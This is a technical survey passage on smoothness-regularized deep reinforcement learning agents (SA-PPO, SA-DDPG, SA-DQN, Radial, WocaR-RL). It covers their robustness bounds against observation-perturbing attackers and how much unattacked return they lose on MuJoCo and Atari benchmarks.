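# Smoothness-regularized reinforcement learning agents: the cost in unperturbed return and robustness to learned attackers

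## Altered observations and how robustness is scored

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network to choose or rate the actions, so it shares a known weakness of neural networks. A change to the input that a person would hardly notice can completely change the output. For example, an agent that wins the Atari game Pong 21 to 0 can lose 0 to 21 when an attacker shifts the brightness of each pixel by at most one part in 255.

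One response is to train smoothness-regularized agents, using a penalty on how much the action can change when the observation changes slightly. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the versions discussed here, SA-PPO, SA-DDPG and SA-DQN.

### The ordinary decision process

At each time step, the environment is in some state $s$. For a simulated walking robot, the state is a list of joint angles and velocities. The agent takes an action $a$ and receives a numerical reward, and the environment moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $p(s' \mid s, a)$. This setup is called a Markov decision process. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the present state and action.

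A policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule for acting: it gives each action a probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ in each state. A discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less, so that a reward $k$ steps away has weight $\gamma^k$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its weight. The value function is the discounted total an agent can expect from a given starting state:

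$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k} \,\middle|\, s_t = s\right]$$

An agent that receives a reward of 1 at every step forever has a value of $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 100 when $\gamma = 0.99$. The action-value function $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the agent's policy afterwards.

Three training algorithms recur in this literature. DQN (deep Q-network) suits tasks with few possible actions. Its network estimates $Q$ for every action, and the agent takes the one with the highest estimate. Training moves each estimate toward the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) handles continuous actions such as motor torques. It trains one network to output a single action and another to estimate $Q$, adjusting the first toward actions with higher estimated $Q$. PPO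 (proximal policy optimization) trains a policy that outputs a probability distribution over actions. It raises the probability of actions that turned out better than average and clips the training objective to discourage large policy changes.

### What the attacker may change

Zhang and colleagues' 2020 paper adds an attacker to this setting and calls the result the state-adversarial Markov decision process. When the true state is $s$, the attacker replaces the agent's observation with $\nu(s)$, and the agent draws its action from $\pi(a \mid \nu(s))$. The reward and next state still depend on the true $s$. For example, corrupting a car's GPS reading doesn't move the car, but the car can crash if it steers by that reading. As Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026) point out in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, any loss in this model comes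 from the agent choosing a poor action, since the attacker changes neither the dynamics nor the rewards.

An attacker with no limits could blank out the observation altogether, so the definition confines $\nu(s)$ to a set $B(s)$ of allowed observations. In nearly all experiments this set is a box around the truth:

$$B(s) = \{\hat{s} : \|\hat{s} - s\|_\infty \le \epsilon\}$$

The budget $\epsilon$ caps the change to each coordinate separately, so the attacker may change every coordinate by the full $\epsilon$ at every step. This threat model excludes larger edits to an image, even if they look natural and keep its meaning. The attacker sees the true state, and many attacks also use the weights of the victim, the fixed, trained agent under attack.

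For a fixed victim the worst case is a well-defined quantity. Zhang and colleagues merge victim and environment into one new decision process, in which the attacker is the agent, its action is the false observation, and its reward is the victim's reward with the sign reversed. An optimal adversary then exists for the same reason that an optimal policy exists in an ordinary process. The victim's value under it satisfies

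$$\tilde{V}(s) = \min_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat{s}) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \tilde{V}(s')\right]$$

The false observation $\hat{s}$ enters only through the policy; everything to the right of the policy depends on the true state. The term $\gamma \tilde{V}(s')$ matters because the most harmful perturbation may barely reduce the victim's reward at this step but lead it to a bad state later. Applying the right-hand side repeatedly to any initial guess converges to the solution. A computer can do this almost instantly for a handful of states, but exact calculation is infeasible for a robot with a hundred continuous sensor readings and dynamics that the attacker can only sample. Most of the difficulties in measuring robustness stem from this.

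### A three-state example

The same paper's appendix contains a process small enough to solve by hand, with $\gamma = 0.99$. It has three states and two actions, "stay" and "move on". Moving on leads from $S_1$ to $S_2$, from $S_2$ to $S_3$ and from $S_3$ back to $S_1$. The reward is 1 for moving on from $S_1$ and for staying in $S_2$ or $S_3$, and 0 otherwise. (The transitions printed in the appendix conflict with its rewards; the rules given here reproduce its values.) The attacker may present any state as any other.

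The best ordinary policy moves on from $S_1$ and stays in the other two states. It earns 1 at every step, so its value is 100 from any starting state. The attacker shows the agent $S_2$ when the true state is $S_1$, and $S_1$ when the true state is $S_2$ or $S_3$. The agent then takes the wrong action in every state, and its value drops to 0. The policy is a table with three correct entries, so the failure is not caused by a neural network. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example in a grid maze, where an attacker that shifts the agent's apparent position by one cell repeatedly drives an optimal table-based agent into a trap.

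An agent that chooses its action by a fair coin toss in every state earns half the available reward, for an expected return of 50. Its expected return under attack is also 50, because it ignores the observations that the attacker alters.

A policy between these two takes the right action for the state it observes with probability $q$, where $q$ is at least one half. Without an attacker, its expected return is $100q$. The attacker can always show it a state that calls for the opposite action, which reduces the expected return to $100(1-q)$. At $q = 0.75$, the returns are 75 without an attacker and 25 with one. Changing $q$ to raise the return under attack by one point lowers the return without an attacker by one point. The gap between the two returns is $100(2q-1)$, which is 100 times the amount by which a false observation can shift the agent's action probabilities. Smoothness regularizers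 penalize that kind of shift.

The example also shows that a single most robust policy may not exist. An agent that always stays is worth 100 from $S_2$ or $S_3$ under any attack, but 0 from $S_1$, while the coin-flipper is worth 50 from all three. Only an agent that always stays can guarantee 100 from both $S_2$ and $S_3$, because the attacker could show any other agent the observation that makes it move. No policy is therefore best from every starting state. This holds for agents without memory, which most work on the state-adversarial process assumes. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (2026) argues that an agent that also uses its past observations can sometimes earn more than any memoryless one by detecting patterns in what the attacker shows it.

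The example is extreme because its attacker can hide the state completely. Realistic perturbation budgets leave most of the observation intact, so an agent might become steadier while losing little or no unperturbed return. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how much return smoothness-regularized agents lose when nobody attacks them and how much they keep under attack. The return they keep also depends on the kind of attacker. Some attackers compute each perturbation by following a gradient, with no training in the environment. Others are policies trained by reinforcement learning to lower one particular victim's return over whole episodes. An agent that looks safe against gradient-based attacks can still fail against a learned attacker.

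### The test beds

Most of the evidence on continuous control comes from tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The agent drives the joints of a simulated body and earns reward mainly for moving forward. Hopper has one leg, Walker2d and HalfCheetah have two and move in a vertical plane, Ant has four, and Humanoid is shaped roughly like a person. In the table, the Humanoid figures come from Zhang and colleagues' 2020 paper and the rest from their 2021 paper. The last column gives the average return of a vanilla agent, which is trained by the same algorithm without any robustness method.

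| Task | Numbers in the state | Usual budget $\epsilon$ | Vanilla PPO, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 0.075 | 3,167 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 0.05 | 4,472 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 0.15 | 7,117 |
| Ant | 111 | 0.15 | 5,687 |
| Humanoid | 376 | 0.075 | 5,271 |

These budgets apply after normalization, which puts the different sensor readings on a common scale. They are conventions and vary a little. The SA-DDPG experiments, for instance, use 0.2 on Ant. Returns can be negative, and on HalfCheetah and Ant a strong enough attack makes the agent run backwards.

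The other test bed is a set of Atari games, in which the observation is the screen and the action is a joystick or button command. Experimenters scale pixel values to between 0 and 1, so the common budget of 1/255 is one brightness level of an ordinary 8-bit image. That is more than an attacker needs against a vanilla agent. In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021), Sun, Zheng and colleagues made a vanilla DQN agent lose every point of Pong with a budget of 0.0002, about a twentieth of one brightness level. Games score on very different scales (Pong runs from −21 to 21, while a good RoadRunner agent scores above 40,000), so an average over games means little.

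### Three scores

Clean return, which papers usually call natural reward, is the total reward an agent earns per episode when its observations are unaltered. The theory above uses discounted sums, but the published tables give the undiscounted total, averaged over a number of episodes, often 50. The agent should run in the same form as it would under attack, since it has no advance information about whether an attacker is present. Venkatesh and colleagues follow this rule with a defense that chooses actions by their worst-case value, which they keep active when measuring clean return.

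Return under attack is the same total while a particular attacker alters the observations. Worst-attack return is the lowest of these totals over all the attacks that somebody tried. If $J(\pi, \nu)$ stands for the expected return of victim $\pi$ under attacker $\nu$, then

$$\min_{\nu \,\in\, \text{tried}} J(\pi, \nu) \;\ge\; \min_{\nu \,\in\, \text{allowed}} J(\pi, \nu)$$

because the attackers that somebody tried are a subset of the ones the budget allows. A better attack can push the left side down. Nothing can push it up, short of discarding attacks. A published worst-attack return is therefore an upper estimate of the true worst case, and a weak set of attacks makes any agent look robust.

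SA-PPO on Ant shows how large the error can be. Zhang and colleagues (2021) attacked each of their agents with hundreds of separately trained adversaries. The lowest return they found for SA-PPO was 2,511, compared with a clean return of 4,292. Sun and colleagues then attacked SA-PPO on the same task, with the same budget, using a new learned attacker, and the return fell to −1,296. The inequality holds only approximately for measured returns, because averages over 50 episodes carry sampling error. But given the reported spread, that sampling error is in the low hundreds, much smaller than the difference of about 3,800 between the two attacked returns.

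Testing against more attackers gives a better estimate of robustness, provided the attackers suit the victim. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) trained 2,328 attackers against each agent and found that the attacker settings that did the most damage to one defense were often ineffective against another. An attacker outside even that large a sample could still do more damage. A guaranteed lower bound on return under attack requires a proof that no allowed perturbation changes the agent's actions, and Zhang and colleagues (2020) obtained one for a whole game only in a case as simple as Pong.

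Some papers also average the return over several attacks, which can hide how badly an agent does under the strongest one. In Sun and colleagues' results, the SA-PPO agent on Ant averages 2,855 across five attacks, one of which is plain random noise, but its minimum return is −1,296. The minimum is more informative here because an attacker who is free to choose will use the most effective attack.

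### Return kept, or fraction kept

Ranking agents by worst-attack return can give a different order from ranking them by the fraction of clean return they keep under that attack. Consider two hypothetical agents on the same task. Agent A has a clean return of 4,000 and a worst-attack return of 3,200, while agent B has 7,000 and 4,200. B earns 1,000 more under attack, but A ranks first by fraction because it keeps 80% of its clean return and B keeps only 60%.

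In published results too, the agent that keeps the larger share of its return can have the lower return under attack. On HalfCheetah, Zhang and colleagues (2021) report an SA-PPO agent whose return falls from 3,632 to 3,028 under the worst attack, keeping 83%. Their own best agent, which has a memory and trains against a learned attacker as well as with a smoothness penalty, falls from 6,157 to 4,806. It keeps only 78%, but its return under attack is 59% higher than SA-PPO's. Andam and colleagues report a similar pair on a newer version of the task. An earlier regularization method called Radial falls from 4,054 to 4,028, keeping 99%, while their own method falls from 4,781 to 4,111, keeping 86%.

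For someone deploying an agent, the absolute return under attack is usually more useful than the fraction kept, because an agent that performs poorly without an attack can still keep a large fraction of its return. One baseline in Zhang and colleagues' 2020 paper is a Humanoid agent whose observations were attacked throughout training, and it never learned to walk properly. Under the strongest attack in that paper, its return falls from 141 to 113, so it keeps 80%, while vanilla PPO falls from 5,271 to 884 and keeps 17%. Few people would prefer the first agent, since its return under attack is still far lower. The fraction is also meaningless when returns are negative, as happens on Ant.

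Comparing clean return with return under attack is still useful for separating a loss caused by the attacker from a loss caused by the training. A low worst-attack return can mean that the agent is easy to fool or that it performs poorly even without an attack. The theoretical guarantees for regularizers address only the first problem, because they bound the gap between clean return and return under the optimal adversary, which Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) analyze in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*. The coin-flipper in the three-state example has a gap of zero but earns only half the available reward.

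## How smoothness regularizers work and what their bounds promise

In the three-state example, the loss under attack was proportional to the shift that a false observation could cause in the agent's action probabilities. Zhang and colleagues proved a general theorem of this kind in their 2020 paper and derived the penalties of SA-PPO, SA-DDPG and SA-DQN from it. The theorem gives a good reason to penalize unsteady actions, but at ordinary discount factors it is too weak to guarantee anything about the agents people train.

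### From steady actions to a bounded loss

The theorem measures a change in behavior by the total variation distance. For two probability distributions over actions, this is

$$D_{TV}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a |p(a) - q(a)|$$

The total variation distance between two action distributions runs from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they have no action in common. Suppose a car can either brake or accelerate, and it brakes with probability 0.9 when it sees the true state and 0.7 when it sees a false one. The distance between the two distributions is then 0.2.

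Theorem 5 of the 2020 paper bounds the value that a policy $\pi$ loses under the optimal adversary:

$$\max_s \left[V_\pi(s) - \tilde{V}(s)\right] \le \alpha \, \max_s \max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s), \pi(\cdot \mid \hat{s})\big), \qquad \alpha = 2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] R_{\max}$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward at any step. The constant $\alpha$ depends on the discount factor and the rewards but not on the policy, so training can tighten the bound only by reducing the distance.

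The proof starts from the fact that an agent given false observations behaves exactly like one that sees the true state and follows a different policy, $\pi'(\cdot \mid s) = \pi(\cdot \mid \nu^*(s))$, where $\nu^*$ is the optimal adversary. Achiam and colleagues' 2017 bound on the difference in return between two policies therefore applies directly.

The bound has two parts. The first is the immediate loss, since the altered action probabilities can lower the expected reward in any given state by at most $2R_{\max}D_{TV}$. The second is the later loss, since altered actions lead to states that the unattacked agent would not have reached, where the agent may earn less for a long time. With discounting, the attacker effectively has $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps at which to interfere, and each interference can affect about $1/(1-\gamma)$ later steps, so $(1-\gamma)$ appears squared.

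### The penalties for the three algorithms

For continuous control, a PPO policy draws its action from a Gaussian distribution. A network computes the mean $\mu(s)$, and the covariance $\Sigma$ is the same in every state. The total variation distance is awkward to compute for most distributions, so Zhang and colleagues bound it by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of how far two distributions differ, through the inequality $D_{TV} \le \sqrt{D_{KL}/2}$. For two Gaussians with the same covariance, the divergence is simple, and SA-PPO adds the following term to the PPO loss:

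$$\kappa \sum_s \max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mu(\hat{s}) - \mu(s)\big)^\top \Sigma^{-1} \big(\mu(\hat{s}) - \mu(s)\big)$$

The sum runs over the states in the trajectories just collected. For a single motor, each term is half the squared shift in the mean torque, with the shift measured in standard deviations of the policy's noise. The regularization weight $\kappa$ replaces the theorem's constant. Zhang and colleagues chose $\kappa$ from six values between 0.003 and 1.

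DDPG outputs one action with no randomness, which breaks the derivation: two different actions, however close, are at total variation distance 1. The paper gets around this by imagining Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ added to each action. For small shifts, the distance is then proportional to the shift divided by $\sigma$, and the SA-DDPG penalty is the shift itself, up to a constant:

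$$\kappa \sum_s \max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \|\pi(s) - \pi(\hat{s})\|_2$$

(The paper's constant is twice what the usual definition of the distance gives. This only rescales $\kappa$.)

For a DQN agent, a perturbation either changes which action has the highest estimated $Q$ or does nothing. SA-DQN therefore penalizes a narrow lead. If $a^*$ is the preferred action at the true observation, the penalty is

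$$\kappa \sum_s \max\left\{\max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \max_{a \ne a^*} \left[Q(\hat{s}, a) - Q(\hat{s}, a^*)\right],\; -c\right\}$$

where $c$ is a small positive constant. Suppose the preferred action leads 5.0 to 4.8 on the true screen, but on the worst allowed screen a rival is ahead by 0.1. The inner expression is then 0.1, and training pushes it down. Once the preferred action leads by at least $c$ on every allowed screen, the expression stays at $-c$ and the penalty no longer affects training. This is a standard loss for robust image classification, with $a^*$ in the role of the correct label. The label comes from the agent's own network, however, so the penalty makes a mistaken preference just as steady as a sound one.

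All three algorithms introduce the penalty gradually. SA-PPO raises the training budget from zero to its full value over the first three quarters of training. SA-DDPG trains without any penalty for the first million of its two million steps, and SA-DQN for the first 1.5 million of its six million.

### Finding the worst nearby observation

Each penalty contains a maximum over all allowed observations, so every training update includes a search for that maximum. The obvious method is to start at the true observation $s$ and repeatedly step in the direction that increases the penalty, but for SA-PPO the gradient at $s$ is zero, so the search never moves. The gradient is zero because the penalty is a squared distance between $\mu(\hat{s})$ and $\mu(s)$, which has its minimum at $\hat{s} = s$. For example, if the mean action is $3x$ for an observation $x$ and the noise has standard deviation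 1, a displacement of $\delta$ gives a penalty of $4.5\delta^2$ with slope $9\delta$, which is zero at $\delta = 0$.

SA-DQN doesn't have this problem, because the difference between two actions' Q-values usually has a nonzero gradient at the true observation, so ordinary projected gradient descent (PGD) works there. PGD takes gradient steps and moves the result back into the allowed box whenever it is outside.

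For SA-PPO and SA-DDPG, one solution is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds random noise to each step:

$$\hat{s}_{k+1} = \text{proj}\left(\hat{s}_k + \eta \nabla \mathcal{R}(\hat{s}_k) + \sqrt{2\eta/\beta}\; \xi\right)$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the penalty at one state, $\eta$ is the step size, $\xi$ is standard Gaussian noise, and $\beta$ is a setting whose larger values make the noise weaker. The projection returns the point to the box. The noise moves the search off the flat spot so that the gradient can guide it. Zhang and colleagues used ten steps for SA-PPO and five for SA-DDPG. The search always ends at an observation in the box, so the penalty it finds can be lower than the true maximum but never higher. An agent can therefore have a small training penalty and still be unsteady at an observation the search missed.

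The original code made this more likely. In their paper on adversarial importance sampling, Andam and colleagues report that the code scaled the noise wrongly. Early in training, when the budget and therefore the step size are small, the noise almost vanished, leaving plain gradient steps from a point where the gradient is zero. Most later robustness code builds on this code and has the same error. They also compared solvers during a training run and found a large gap between the SGLD estimate and the one from convex relaxation. One step of power iteration, a different search method, did better than ten SGLD steps. Power iteration evaluates the penalty at an actual observation, so it can't overshoot the maximum, and its higher estimate means that SGLD was falling short.

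Convex relaxation errs in the other direction, toward overestimating the penalty. It replaces the search with a calculation that covers every allowed observation at once. A network's output is hard to maximize because of its nonlinear units. For example, suppose the input $z$ to the common unit that outputs $\max(0, z)$ can lie anywhere between −1 and 2. The possible input-output pairs form a bent line from $(-1, 0)$ through $(0, 0)$ to $(2, 2)$. Relaxation replaces the bent line with the whole triangle between those corners. Maximizing over this larger set is much easier, and the result can't be below the true maximum. Training then lowers a guaranteed upper limit on the true penalty.

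The bounds from convex relaxation are loose. The version that needs the least computation, interval bound propagation, tracks only a lower and an upper limit for each unit. If one unit computes $x$ and another $-x$, with $x$ between −1 and 1, their sum is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −2 to 2. These errors accumulate from layer to layer, so the regularizer penalizes the agent for instability it doesn't have. Zhang and colleagues used a tighter version that is a few times slower than an ordinary pass through the network. On Atari, training took about 15 hours for a vanilla DQN agent, 40 for SA-DQN with a gradient search and 50 with convex relaxation. Convex relaxation can also prove, for some observations, that no allowed perturbation changes the agent's action.

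### Putting numbers into the theorem

The experiments use a discount factor of 0.99. The constant is then

$$\alpha = 2\left[1 + \frac{0.99}{0.0001}\right] R_{\max} = 19{,}802\, R_{\max}$$

If rewards are never negative, the agent's value lies between 0 and $100R_{\max}$, so no attacker can destroy more than $100R_{\max}$. Theorem 5 adds to this only if the total variation distance is below $100/19{,}802$, or about 0.005. In other words, a false observation may move at most half a percent of the agent's action probability. (If rewards can be as negative as they are positive, the threshold is 1%.)

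For one Gaussian action dimension, a shift of $\delta$ in the mean gives a KL divergence of $\delta^2/2\sigma^2$ and therefore a distance of at most $\delta/2\sigma$. The mean has to move by less than about 1% of the standard deviation. Using the exact distance instead of the KL inequality raises this limit only to 1.3%. With several joints the squared shifts add up, so each joint's mean can move even less.

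Trained agents do not come close to this. Zhang and colleagues used relaxation to compute upper bounds on the KL divergence that a perturbation within the budget can cause. The last two columns of the table show the total variation distance implied by their bounds for SA-PPO and the loss that Theorem 5 allows at that distance.

| Task | KL limit, vanilla PPO | KL limit, SA-PPO | Distance allowed, SA-PPO | Loss allowed, in multiples of $R_{\max}$ |
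|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 32.16 | 0.1232 | 0.25 | 4,900 |
| Walker2d | 31.56 | 0.0983 | 0.22 | 4,400 |
| Humanoid | 925,140 | 3.529 | 1 (the maximum) | 19,800 |

The penalty clearly works, lowering the limit on the KL divergence by a factor of at least 260 on every task. But with non-negative rewards the loss can't exceed $100R_{\max}$, so the theorem's limit of $4{,}400R_{\max}$ guarantees nothing. For the theorem to give a useful limit on the loss, the KL divergence would have to be below about 0.00005, and the KL limits for Hopper and Walker2d are roughly 2,000 times that. Relaxation overstates the true shift, but it would have to overstate the shift in the mean more than 40-fold for the true KL divergence to be that small.

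SA-DDPG does no better. On Hopper, the certified shift in its action averages 0.05, on a scale from −1 to 1. Bringing the total variation distance below 0.005 would require imaginary noise with a standard deviation of about 4, roughly four times the largest possible action.

Part of the weakness comes from the generality of the theorem, which assumes nothing about the environment. Consider an agent that earns 1 for each correct action, and for which a single wrong action ends all reward forever. Its value without an attack is 100. If the attacker can make it err with probability 0.01 at each step, its value falls to

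$$\frac{0.99}{1 - 0.99 \times 0.99} \approx 49.7$$

Half the value is lost at a total variation distance of only 0.01. For very small distances, the loss in this process is about 10,000 times the distance, so no proof that covers every environment could bring the constant below $10{,}000R_{\max}$, about half its present size. In the three-state process, a wrong action loses only that step's reward. The loss there is 100 times the distance, and the theorem's bound is 198 times the true loss. Walking robots are between these two cases because they recover from most small errors, but a fall ends the episode on Hopper and Walker2d.

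The size of $\alpha$ also explains why earlier methods generally avoid using it as the regularization weight. The clean value minus $\alpha$ times the distance is a guaranteed return under attack. An agent trained to maximize this guarantee would keep the distance below 0.005, because above that the subtracted term exceeds any return it could achieve. It would act almost identically on all observations within the budget, however much clean return it lost. Using a hand-tuned weight $\kappa$ avoids this but gives up the guarantee.

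### Averages, stale data and missing noise

Theorem 5 takes the largest distance over all states, while the penalties add up the distance over the states in a batch. An agent with a low average could still be very unsteady in a few rare states. Zhang and colleagues made the substitution because a sum is easier to optimize. Andam and colleagues supplied a justification in September 2026, in their paper on regularization bounds. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected discounted return without an attack and $J(\pi^{wc})$ the return under the optimal adversary. Their version is

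$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^{wc}) \le \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^\pi}\big[D_{TV}(\pi, \pi^{wc})[s]\big]$$

where $d^\pi$ is the discounted distribution of states that the unattacked agent visits. An average over those states is enough, because the constant already allows for the drift into other states. The price is that the result covers the expected return from the usual starting states, whereas Theorem 5 covers every possible starting state.

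The constant also differs, because the 2020 proof left out a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ in the term for immediate reward loss. At a discount factor of 0.99, the correction raises the constant from $19{,}802\,R_{\max}$ to $20{,}000\,R_{\max}$, which is too small a change to affect the numerical test above.

For SA-DQN, the distance at each state is 0 or 1, so the average in the averaged version of the bound is the share of visited states in which the attacker can change the action. This version of the bound is informative only if that share is below 0.5%.

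PPO adds another term to the bound because it collects each batch with the previous version of the policy. Andam and colleagues show that, at the same discount factor, this term is $40{,}000R_{\max}$ times the average distance between the old and new policies. The penalty omits the term and leaves it to PPO's clipping, which discourages changes of more than 20% in the probability of any action. Changes within that limit can still produce a distance of 0.1, which would add $4{,}000R_{\max}$ to the bound.

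The theorem often doesn't describe the agent used at test time either. Andam and colleagues, for example, report final scores for deterministic policies, which always take the mean action. For such a policy, any change in the action, however slight, gives a total variation distance of 1, so the theorem gives no useful bound. The penalty still keeps the mean action steady, but it measures shifts in the mean relative to the noise used in training. The same shift is therefore penalized less when the noise is larger, and it remains at test time after the noise is removed.

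### Penalties that take reward into account

The SA penalties depend only on the size of a change in action, so a change that makes a robot fall is penalized as much as a harmless one of the same size. Two later regularizers use estimates of reward to distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones.

Radial (also written RADIAL), which Oikarinen and colleagues introduced in 2021, applies the ordinary training loss to a pessimistic version of the policy. For PPO this involves the advantage $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, which is positive for actions that are better than the policy's average. PPO multiplies the advantage by the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one. Radial puts a worst-case probability in the numerator:

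$$L^{\text{Radial}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\min\big(r^{wc} A,\; \text{clip}(r^{wc}, 1 \pm c)\, A\big)\right], \qquad r^{wc} = \frac{\pi^{wc}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}$$

with $c$ usually 0.2. If the action was good, $\pi^{wc}$ is the lowest probability that an attacker could give it, and if it was bad, the highest. Suppose the agent applied a torque of 0.5, its mean torque is 0.4 with standard deviation 0.2, and relaxation shows that an attacker can move the mean anywhere between 0.1 and 0.7. If the torque was a good choice, Radial evaluates it with the mean at 0.1, which cuts its probability density to 15% of the unattacked value. If it was a bad choice, Radial puts the mean at 0.5, and the density rises by 13%. Training can improve the loss by narrowing the interval or by moving it toward better actions. Where all actions are equally good, the advantage is zero and unsteadiness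 costs nothing.

When Andam and colleagues reimplemented Radial, they found that the original code departs from this formula. The code also includes the unperturbed probability ratio in the minimum, and it mixes the robust and ordinary losses so that increasing the weight on one decreases the weight on the other.

Radial looks at one step at a time, using advantages from unattacked trajectories. WocaR-RL, published by Liang and colleagues in 2022, looks further ahead. It trains an additional network $\underline{Q}$ to estimate the return after an action if the attacker interferes at every later step. The training target for this network is

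$$y = r + \gamma \min_{\hat{a} \in A_{adv}(s')} \underline{Q}(s', \hat{a})$$

where $A_{adv}(s')$ is the set of actions that an attacker could induce in the next state $s'$. Convex relaxation supplies the set, and a 50-step gradient search finds the worst action in it. This needs no attacks in the environment, because the ordinary trajectories contain everything else. The policy then trains on the PPO loss with $\underline{Q}$ in place of the advantage, which favors actions that remain good under attack.

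WocaR-RL also includes the SA penalty, weighted in each state by the agent's ordinary value minus the lowest $\underline{Q}$ of any action. The penalty therefore counts most where a wrong action would do the most harm. According to Andam and colleagues, the published code leaves this weight out.

### Bounds for Radial and WocaR-RL

Researchers had noticed that adding the SA penalty to Radial or WocaR-RL made the agents more robust. Andam and colleagues set out to explain this by deriving a bound for each method in the style of Theorem 5. Write $\Delta$ for the loss $J(\pi) - J(\pi^{wc})$ and $\bar{D}$ for the average total variation distance over the states that the unattacked agent visits. Their bound for Radial is

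$$\Delta \le -\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^\pi,\, a \sim \pi^{wc}}\left[A^\pi(s,a)\right] + \frac{2\gamma \max|A^\pi|}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\bar{D}$$

The first term is Radial's loss without the clipping. It estimates the damage from worse actions in the states that the unattacked agent visits. The second term is the SA penalty, which covers the agent's drift into other states. Radial ignores this drift. Combining the two makes sense because a low Radial loss limits the total damage only if the attacker can't also steer the agent into those other states.

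The constant now depends on the largest advantage instead of the largest reward, which tightens the bound when no single action changes the return much. If the largest advantage is $0.1R_{\max}$, the bound becomes informative at a distance of about 0.05, ten times the earlier threshold. If one wrong action can end all reward, the largest advantage is $100R_{\max}$ and the bound is about 100 times weaker than the bound for the SA penalty alone.

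The bound for WocaR-RL has the same form:

$$\Delta \le -\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^\pi,\, a \sim \pi}\left[A^\pi_{wc}(s,a)\right] + \frac{4R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\bar{D}$$

where $A^\pi_{wc}$ is the advantage when the attacker interferes at all later steps. This one explains less than it seems to. By a standard identity, which the paper itself uses elsewhere, the first term is exactly $-\Delta$. The inequality therefore reads $\Delta \le -\Delta + 2\alpha\bar{D}$, with $\alpha$ now the corrected constant, and this rearranges to $\Delta \le \alpha\bar{D}$, the bound for the SA penalty alone. The WocaR-RL term adds no information. For a fixed $\bar{D}$, lowering it would even mean a larger loss under attack.

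A different theorem in the same paper supports WocaR-RL better. It gives a lower bound on how much the return under attack improves from the previous policy, $\pi_k$, to the new one. The bound is the new policy's expected worst-case advantage, measured against $\pi_k$ and divided by $1-\gamma$, minus one term for unsteady actions and another for the size of the policy update. This fits the algorithm, which optimizes each new policy against the worst-case values of the last one. The SA penalty shrinks one of the subtracted terms. The paper also uses bounds of this kind, with estimates of their constants, to adjust the regularization weight automatically during training.

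The constants in all these bounds are still in the thousands, so the evidence for combining penalties is mainly experimental. Andam and colleagues found that adding the SA penalty raised the worst-attack return of both Radial and WocaR-RL on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. For Radial on Walker2d, it rose from 543 to 3,977. WocaR-RL gained even more on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, but its baseline was a version without the SA penalty, which Liang and colleagues had included in the original method.

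## How much clean return the regularized agents lose

The theoretical bounds don't determine how much a smoothness penalty changes return when nobody attacks, and published results vary widely. In one comparison the regularized agent earned 49% less than the vanilla agent, and in another it earned more than twice as much. Much of this variation depends on how well the vanilla agent performed.

### Continuous control

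The table gives average clean returns over 50 episodes, with the change from the vanilla agent in parentheses. The PPO results for Ant and HalfCheetah come from Zhang and colleagues' 2021 paper, which used only the convex relaxation solver for SA-PPO. The other rows come from Zhang and colleagues' 2020 paper.

| Algorithm and task | Vanilla | Regularized, SGLD | Regularized, convex relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
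| PPO, Hopper | 3,168 | 3,523 (+11%) | 3,704 (+17%) |
| PPO, Walker2d | 4,620 | 4,912 (+6%) | 4,487 (−3%) |
| PPO, Humanoid | 5,271 | 6,624 (+26%) | 6,401 (+21%) |
| PPO, Ant | 5,687 | – | 4,292 (−25%) |
| PPO, HalfCheetah | 7,117 | – | 3,632 (−49%) |
| DDPG, Hopper | 3,302 | 3,068 (−7%) | 3,128 (−5%) |
| DDPG, Walker2d | 1,870 | 3,318 (+77%) | 4,540 (+143%) |
| DDPG, Ant | 1,487 | 2,186 (+47%) | 2,254 (+52%) |

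The 2020 paper also tested SA-DDPG on two small tasks. Every agent earned the full 1,000 points for balancing a pendulum. On Reacher, where a jointed arm moves its tip to a target and returns are negative, the vanilla agent scored −4.4 and the regularized agents scored −5.2 and −5.4.

The 2020 paper's results suggest that smoothness regularization reduces unperturbed return very little and often raises it. The 2021 paper added two PPO tasks, and on both the regularized agent earned much less unperturbed return than the unregularized one. It also reports returns for SA-PPO of 3,705 on Hopper and 4,487 on Walker2d, but these are so close to the 2020 figures that they are probably the same measurements, so they don't independently confirm the earlier results.

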